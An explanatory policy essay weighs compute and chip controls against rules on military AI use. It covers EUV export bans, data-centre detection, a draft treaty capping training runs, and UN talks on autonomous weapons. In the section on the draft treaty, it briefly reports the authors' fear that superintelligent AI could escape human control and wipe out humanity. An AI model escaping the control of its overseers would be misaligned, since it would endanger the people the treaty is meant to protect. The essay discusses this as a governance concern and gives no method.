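# Whether to Govern AI Chips and Developers or Military Uses of AI

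## What can be controlled, from chips to weapons

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone footage, recognise targets and steer weapons towards them. Some governments, researchers and campaigners fear that AI's spread will make war more likely, but they disagree about where to set limits. An *input control* limits what a state or company needs to build advanced AI: the chips, the data centres that house them, and the work of the companies that train the most capable systems. A *use rule* limits what armed forces do with AI, for instance by banning certain weapons or requiring that humans decide whether to launch nuclear missiles.

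Limits on AI chips and developers and limits on military uses of AI are both forms of arms control when states agree on them. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre use the term for agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. They point out that past agreements applied at very different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. The treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions forbid states to make or stockpile the weapons. New START, between the United States and Russia, capped how many nuclear weapons each side could field, and other agreements only restrict how armies use a weapon in war. At every stage, the parties face the problem of verifying that each of them does what it promised. Sometimes inspectors do this on site, but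 for the US-Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s, each side relied on its own intelligence services.

Nuclear powers usually negotiate such limits for the sake of strategic stability, a condition in which no rival has a strong reason to strike first or to rush into arms. It has two parts, and one can exist without the other. Crisis stability holds when neither side, at a tense moment, thinks it would gain by attacking first. Arms-race stability holds when neither side thinks it must build faster to avoid falling behind. Two rivals with missiles hidden in submarines may have no reason to shoot first and still try to outbuild each other for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two analysts for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has examples of both concerns. The states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 wanted to avoid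 an expensive race in warships, whereas later limits on intermediate-range missiles and missile defences dealt with weapons that could make a crisis more dangerous. AI could weaken arms-race stability through a contest to train ever more powerful models, and crisis stability through software that hurries a decision to strike.

### From chip-making tools to data centres

A general-purpose AI model used to advise a military headquarters depends on chips made with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that use it; ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML". According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), each machine costs $150 million to $400 million and contains more than 100,000 parts,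 and the Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019. Export licences suit this step because one seller and the governments that license its sales control it. Outsiders can follow the trade fairly well, since few machines are sold and they need regular servicing.

Older equipment is the weak point. Deep ultraviolet machines use light of a longer wavelength, but a chipmaker can still print fine features with them by exposing the most critical layers two, three or four times. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022 without any EUV machines (a smaller figure means a newer generation of chip-making). This method is expensive. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than the equivalent at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and that as few as a fifth of the chips are usable. The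 institute wants tighter controls and so has reason to stress this weakness, yet it puts China's output at only 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

Designers such as Nvidia, manufacturers such as TSMC and, again, their governments control the chips themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Governments can apply export controls to chips, and an international registry could record who owns them. When the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022, it targeted data-centre processors and exempted consumer devices such as gaming chips.

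Developers of the largest models need tens of thousands of these processors working together, and that many chips are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and electricity substations. The group uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers draw, then uses that figure to estimate how many chips are inside. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The largest site that Epoch AI lists as observed, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, held about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

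Satellite images can miss AI data centers, and they don't show who is using the chips inside. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database often misses sites below 100 megawatts, and a standard Amazon building with no obvious fans outside can hold tens of thousands of chips. Cloud firms own many of the buildings and rent out the computing power, so the owner and the user are often different companies. Amazon, for example, owns the New Carlisle site in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. A government can inspect such a building, cap its size, or require the owner to report its customers, but only the reporting requirement tells the government whose work the chips are doing.

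### From training run to command post

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large body of data, and engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Running the model, also called inference, means passing new input through the trained weights. A single pass takes far less compute than training. The companies or state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

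During training, the developer and its cloud provider are in control, and outsiders see very little. Satellite images can show the data center but not what its chips are computing. A state can require the developer to report, usually when training exceeds a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Until then, Sastry and colleagues note, only the companies had known the specifics of their largest runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

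A trained model is a file of weights. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model and cut customers off, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Lamberth and Scharre cite LLaMA, a Meta language model that leaked onto the message board 4chan, and GPT-3, for which others had released an open equivalent within 14 months. They conclude that control through compute works best at the training stage and much less well afterwards. This is true for a single copy, but running a model for millions of users, or running thousands of copies at once, also takes data centres. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that most AI compute already went to running models. A state with a stolen model but few chips could therefore use it only on a limited scale.

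Once a model has been trained, a defence ministry or its contractor can adapt it with a little more training on military data, which takes much less compute than the original run. Whoever holds the weights and the data controls this step, and it is not visible from outside. The developer can write limits into its contract, and the ministry can set standards for testing and purchase, but a foreign government cannot see either.

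The same goes for fitting the model into a command system. The most sensitive case is nuclear command, meaning the people, systems and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to authorise and launch nuclear weapons. Ministries and senior commanders decide what part AI plays in it. Lamberth and Scharre judge that an adversary probably could not observe whether they kept to a restriction, so a rule at this stage depends mostly on their promise to follow it.

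In war, commanders in the field make the decisions. Other states can see some of the resulting conduct, such as where strikes land or how an uncrewed ship behaves near their own vessels, so they can agree on rules for it without examining the underlying code. Lamberth and Scharre propose similar rules for autonomous ships. But outsiders cannot see whether an officer weighed the model's advice or simply approved it.

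### A drone's model and a general model

The software in a small attack drone has a much shorter history. It only has to pick out a vehicle or a soldier in a camera image. In March 2025, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported that Ukrainian firms were training small models on small datasets, often building on free computer-vision software, so that the models would run on cheap chips aboard the drone. The firms sell the software on a compact chip, sometimes with a camera, as a module that fits many kinds of aircraft. One Ukrainian maker's modules cost roughly $70 each, according to the Kyiv Independent.

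The common version of this technology is "last-mile targeting". A pilot clicks on an object on the screen, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming breaks the radio link. CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Such a drone does not meet this definition because a human still picks the target.

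CSIS saw no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025. On 6 July 2026, however, a Russian Molniya drone selected its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). It carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. Nvidia describes the Orin as a low-cost product for civilian robotics and machine vision, according to a New York Times report relayed by Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026). *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) describes a Swedish start-up's attack drone that also picks its own targets and bombs them, using a small model with no human input or outside communications.

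Controls on EUV machines, data-centre chips and large training runs do almost nothing about these drones, partly because the drones need so little computing power and partly because small leaks matter more. Lamberth and Scharre observe that limits on large-scale compute can work even if some chips slip through, because a forbidden developer has to assemble so many of them. A hundred smuggled data-centre chips are too few to train a frontier model, but a hundred smuggled Jetson modules can equip a hundred drones. Sastry and colleagues, who set out the case for governing compute, accept that specialised military AI probably needs other methods, and they would leave small-scale computing outside the controls altogether.

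That leaves rules on the weapon and its use, which states have long discussed under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Such rules are hard to verify because a drone with target-recognition software can look just like one without it, and an army can change the software after an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states could ban all small armed drones, with or without such software, because the airframe is visible. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, so it is hard to imagine Ukraine or Russia accepting such a ban.

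Wreckage offers only limited evidence after the fact. In August 2026, the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported another Orin, this time in a cruise missile, but said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. The module from the Zaporizhzhia attack was unencrypted, which presumably made it easier to examine. CSIS notes that Ukraine encrypts its onboard software to stop the enemy from copying it, and such encryption would also hinder an arms inspector.

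For general models, the position is nearly the reverse. Input controls apply before a model exists, whatever its builders intend to do with it. This also makes them blunt, because a model that drafts a strike plan may also write software for a hospital, and a cap on its training limits both uses. A rule on military use leaves the hospital's use unrestricted, but it has to be followed inside a headquarters that no rival can enter.

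How well these controls could prevent war therefore depends on which danger they reduce. Limits on training affect the race for a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals, while limits on weapons and command systems affect what happens when armed forces already face each other. It also matters whether a rival can check compliance, which is easier for a building the size of Prometheus than for a few lines of code. Rivals would also have to agree to the limits. Few states can train a frontier model, while many can arm a drone, so a deal on training needs fewer states to sign, but those states have the most to give up.

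## The case for agreed limits on compute and frontier developers

Supporters of limits on compute want states to act before the most dangerous military capabilities exist. A government cannot tell in advance whether a rival's next model will be able to find weaknesses in its air defences or break into its command networks, but it can estimate how much compute the rival needs to train that model. If more compute reliably yields more capable models, a shared limit slows both sides' development of all these capabilities, so neither has to race for fear that the other is racing.

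Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this argument into a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their main fear is artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, which they think could escape human control and wipe out humanity. War is a secondary concern, but they list capabilities that undermine deterrence and reward a first strike among the dangers, and they argue that halting AI progress would help there too. A state that worries only about war could therefore support their treaty, but it would be accepting limits designed for a larger threat.

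### Why supporters single out compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute matters a great deal to AI and that governments can control it. For the first claim, they report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Developers paid for this growth because a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws. Each year, though, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance.

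They name four properties in support of the second claim. Compute is *detectable*, since a large training cluster in 2024 could draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip busy with one user's work can't do another's. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas there is no good unit for a research team's talent. Finally, it comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, and Sastry and colleagues cite figures showing that TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020 and that Nvidia had over 90 percent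 of the market for data-centre graphics chips.

Some of these properties help a treaty more than others. Excludability and concentration mainly strengthen the states that control the supply chain, and the United States already exploits both through its export controls. Two rivals negotiating as equals would rely more on detection and measurement, because each must be able to check the other's total compute and both must agree on the unit of measurement. Concentration could also fade. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give an excluded country a reason to build its own supply chain.

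### Counting a training run

The size of a training run is a simple product:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in a common training format. A developer that ran 10,000 of them for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation would perform 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.59 million, or about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

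A developer with half as many chips can do the same total amount of computation by running them twice as long. A ceiling on total computation therefore needs a second limit, on how many chips anyone may run without supervision. Scher and colleagues set this limit at 16 H100-equivalents. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, under the fairly generous assumptions of 50 percent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in little more than a day.

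### The treaty, article by article

Under Article III of the draft, the United States and China form the first Executive Council, which decides by consensus and oversees a technical body that runs the system. Article IV bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It also bans using more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to further train an existing model, because dozens of models already exceed the main ceiling and developers have published the weights of many. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need no permission, but a developer that plans a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP must open its code and data to reviewers, use only approved methods, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

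Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training, so they propose limiting training compute instead. Their limit is slightly below the compute used to train the leading models of August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

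Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, each state must bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can still use them, and large data centres can stay where they are. The technical body tracks new chips from the factory onwards, and parties normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. The council may also cap yearly chip production. Inspectors check that the chips are running existing models rather than training forbidden ones, and if they cannot tell, the chips must be switched off. Most methods for such checks still need years of development, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

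For armed forces, this amounts to a freeze. None of the fifteen articles restricts how a military uses the models it already has, and a defence ministry could adapt one with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of extra training without asking anyone. States would also keep their chips, which makes breakout possible, meaning a quick move from compliance to a forbidden capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled their chips and chip factories, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips for their civilian value and rely on inspection and enforcement.

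A limit on compute would soon become ineffective if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. Article VIII therefore bans or controls research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains legal. Under Article IX, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. The research controls are still the most intrusive part of the plan, because they cover people's work and publications as well as machines. A small team with a new idea is also much harder to detect than a data centre.

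If a state cheats, Article XI provides for sanctions, extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware. Article XII allows any party to sabotage, seize or, as a last resort, bomb the equipment of a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. The other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. Under Article XV, a state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still be attacked if it resumes forbidden work. Scher and colleagues admit that holding a state to such terms is difficult. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

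The enforcement articles are weakest against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Because the council works by consensus, either could block a special inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. Each would still have its own intelligence services and could act alone on what they found. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, but China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that either China or the United States would accept the bombing of a data centre near one of its cities as a measured action. If the aim is to prevent war, the risk of a war over enforcement has to count against the treaty.

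### How low the ceiling should be

Supporters of a ceiling disagree by a factor of a thousand about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the draft treaty with three other plans from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column of the table applies the formula above to the same 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

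| Plan | Bans training above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | none given | 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years |

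A developer with more chips would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP much sooner, so two of the proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would cap it at 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and Aguirre at 10<sup>20</sup>, roughly the peak output of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s respectively. Meta's Prometheus site would far exceed both caps if it ran as one system. Even at full utilisation, a developer would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP under the lower cap and nearly four months under the higher one. The delay would give other states some time to notice a violation and respond.

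A lower ceiling on training compute would do more to restrain an arms race. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would immediately stop competition in large training runs, while rivals could keep competing until they reached a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>, which is ten times the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. But a lower ceiling is harder to police, because a violator needs fewer chips and can hide them in a smaller building.

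### Duties on developers at home

No state has signed such a treaty, but some governments already use training compute to decide which developers must meet special requirements. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with yearly revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. A training run on the 10,000 H100s in the example would pass the European threshold in about a month and the Californian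 one in nearly ten months.

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than lawmakers can write detailed rules.

Members of Congress proposed several competing plans in 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of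 state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) said that another bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. Senate negotiators went further in September and sought to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

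The European and Californian laws do not cap training, so a developer that meets its duties can train as large a model as it can afford. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. These laws do little to restrain an arms race directly, but they get companies used to counting their compute and regulators used to receiving reports, and a treaty would need both. Scher and colleagues outline a gradual approach in which the United States and China first notify each other of large training runs and only later negotiate a ceiling.

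### One limit on training or many rules on use

Governments regulate most products by how people use them, and Sastry and colleagues expect rules on the use of AI as well. But they argue that such rules cannot contain the worst dangers on their own. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so regulators are unlikely to find every copy, especially if a foreign state has stolen the weights. Even one small, obscure installation can do great harm, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or a computer virus that then spreads by itself. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes place in a few large facilities before any copies exist. Sastry and colleagues compare controls at this stage with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the chemicals used to make weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

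The same reasoning applies to military uses. Suppose two rivals want to keep AI from rushing their commanders into a strike and from breaking into each other's early-warning networks. Rules on use would require them to define each forbidden practice, find a way to verify compliance inside the other's headquarters, and reopen talks whenever a new application appeared. A cap on training compute would slow progress in the general-purpose models behind both practices, and neither side would have to predict how the other's officers would use them.

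A ceiling only works if the rival still needs a large new model, so the case for one is strongest for capabilities that no state has yet. It does not help against drones that run small models, or against systems that armed forces have already built on existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, states must also control how people run it, which requires more invasive checks. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not yet obviously capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves. That judgment is little guide to the risks in war, because a much weaker model could mislead a general in a crisis.

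### The cost to civilian uses

A ceiling on training cannot avoid restricting civilian models, so Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up beneficial capabilities, and they think the halt might last for decades. To limit the loss, they would let people keep using current models and factories keep making chips. The technical body could also exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main ceiling. As a more general safeguard, Sastry and colleagues say governments should use compute controls only where the danger justifies acting before any harm occurs.

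The exemptions work reasonably well for specialised models, such as one that reads X-rays, because these have limited military use. They work much less well for general-purpose models. People may find valuable uses for these that nobody planned, and the skills that help a chemist find a drug may also help a weapons laboratory. To exempt such a model, officials would have to decide what it was for and make sure that nobody used it for anything else, which brings back the difficulties that a ceiling was supposed to avoid. Since the Executive Council can veto exemptions, the United States and China could also each hold up the other's most promising commercial projects while claiming to act out of caution.

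How much weight a state should give this loss depends on which danger concerns it. Scher and colleagues base their argument on a chance of human extinction of around 10 percent, and compared with that risk, going years without better models looks like a small loss. A government that doubts this figure and mainly wants to avoid a war has less to gain from the same sacrifice. It has more reason to choose a ceiling nearer 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or to begin with an agreement that states notify each other of large training runs, and to keep the stricter limits in reserve.

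## The case for rules on autonomous weapons

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons want limits to apply where the harm happens, when a weapon selects a target and strikes it. Such rules leave civilian AI alone and cover the small drones that compute limits miss.

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, already binds armed forces. It requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off any attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the protocol's parties to review whether each new weapon is lawful. Armed forces could therefore start applying a rule on autonomous weapons fairly quickly through their existing lawyers, manuals and courts, whereas a ceiling on AI training runs would need a new inspectorate. Supporters of a new weapons rule think existing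 law is too general, because a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. But at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Most states want to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Fewer states support a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in mid-November in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous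 weapons*.

The case for rules on autonomous weapons is mainly humanitarian, and an army could obey every rule and still start a war. The rules would help keep the peace chiefly by making accidents less likely. If two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, limiting where and for how long a drone may search for targets lowers the chance that it sinks a ship by mistake. A working off switch gives commanders a chance to stop after the first shot. These rules would not slow a race to build more capable general models.

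### Two bans, and limits on everything else

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has recommended the same basic design since 2021. States would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest.

One ban covers weapons with effects that users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. A commander cannot judge whether an attack will spare a school if nobody can predict what the weapon will hit. A drone whose software kept changing what counts as a target during flight would probably fall under this ban. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats such a rule as a practical form of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

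The other ban covers weapons that target people. The ICRC would define them as weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", which is how the 1997 landmine treaty defines anti-personnel mines. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the weapon would have to recognise them. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

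This ban is easier to dispute. Few civilians remain near the trenches in eastern Ukraine, so an officer there could argue that a machine that fires at anyone in a certain strip of ground discriminates no worse than artillery. But a gun crew can cease fire when an observer reports a white flag. An autonomous weapon would need software that reliably recognises surrender, including by a wounded man who cannot raise his hands.

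For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. It would also keep the weapons away from civilians and require a human who can supervise them and switch them off. The strictest limit is on targets, which could only be "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target while it carries troops, but may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would also rule out targets like the petrol station that a Russian drone hit in Zaporizhzhia, although no rule can stop software from mistaking a lorry for a tank. Armies would be at a real disadvantage under this limit, since both sides in Ukraine move men and ammunition in ordinary vans, which these weapons could not target.

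Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, wants a similar treaty based on "meaningful human control". It would ban autonomous weapons that inherently operate without such control or that target people, and require meaningful human control over all others.

### What the experts agreed in September

States negotiate about these weapons mainly under the CCW, a framework treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Its Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted, by consensus, a report with non-binding "elements" for a future instrument.

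The elements do include a definition, which the American delegate said had long eluded the group. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as describing an autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The elements exclude cases in which those planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time of the strike. Most of Ukraine's "last-mile" drones would therefore fall outside the definition, because a pilot clicks on the target, while the drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia would presumably fall within it.

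The phrase "operating together" may be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, meaning those that a weapon needs to work. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a modern network almost any sensor or analysis program may pass data to almost any weapon. Under the looser wording, such equipment might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could contribute to an attack, and states might have to review its legality. A general-purpose model that picked targets and sent them straight to a missile battery might also count. However, In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

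The elements' provisions on human control are close to the ICRC's restrictions. States should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and humans always remain responsible for their use. States should also set suitable limits on an operation's scale, targets, duration and area, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust machines too readily.

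The final text includes neither of the ICRC's two bans. A draft from July still prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final version. The restriction to military objectives by nature had disappeared before July. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had forced deletions and some fundamental changes at the last minute. France nevertheless found "clear prohibitions" in the report. The ICRC replied, in effect, that these only confirm general principles of existing law, which would mean they forbid nothing new.

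Delegations also disagreed about what the elements were for. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the elements set no new legal standards and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the elements understated the group's progress but gave states enough to start negotiating.

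### The Review Conference

The elements went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. By then, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, up from 42 in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These states still had to agree with the United States and Russia on what the group should do next.

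Washington proposed a non-binding instrument. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year and thought that negotiators could settle the remaining disputes along the way. 日本時事新聞 compares these plans with another from the conference papers and with the final decision:

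| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Plan in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

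Some European governments had left themselves room for compromise. In September France said the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Britain asked for a mandate that built on the report and preserved the agreement behind it. The European Union backed an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without insisting on a legal form, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

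Russia was more obstructive. Its foreign ministry called restrictions "premature", and EconoTimes, citing Euronews, reports that Russian diplomats objected to the presence of observers, including the EU and civil-society groups. The official documents record that delegates failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure, but not who caused the deadlock.

China has kept its position vague. It told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate acceptable to all. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it described these as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features, so such a ban would barely restrict China.

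The conference gave the expert group two more years to write the instrument itself, rather than only list elements for one. In 2028 the group must also recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries refused the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The group can now do useful drafting, but the states have only postponed their main disagreement.

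The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can veto a decision. A state rarely has to use its veto openly, because the others weaken their proposals in advance. The veto applies to procedure as well as substance. In November 2025, amid a dispute over observers, the parties' annual meeting was cut to 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and delegates skipped the general debate. The expert group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

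Many governments accept this because it keeps the main military powers in the talks. India, Japan and South Korea all gave a version of that reason in September. States that lose patience could use the General Assembly, which decides by majority, or negotiate among themselves, as the states behind the landmine ban did. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, though that conference might still follow the custom of consensus.

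### Promises without a treaty

Governments have also made political commitments, which need no ratification and have no legal force. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also promise to maintain the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

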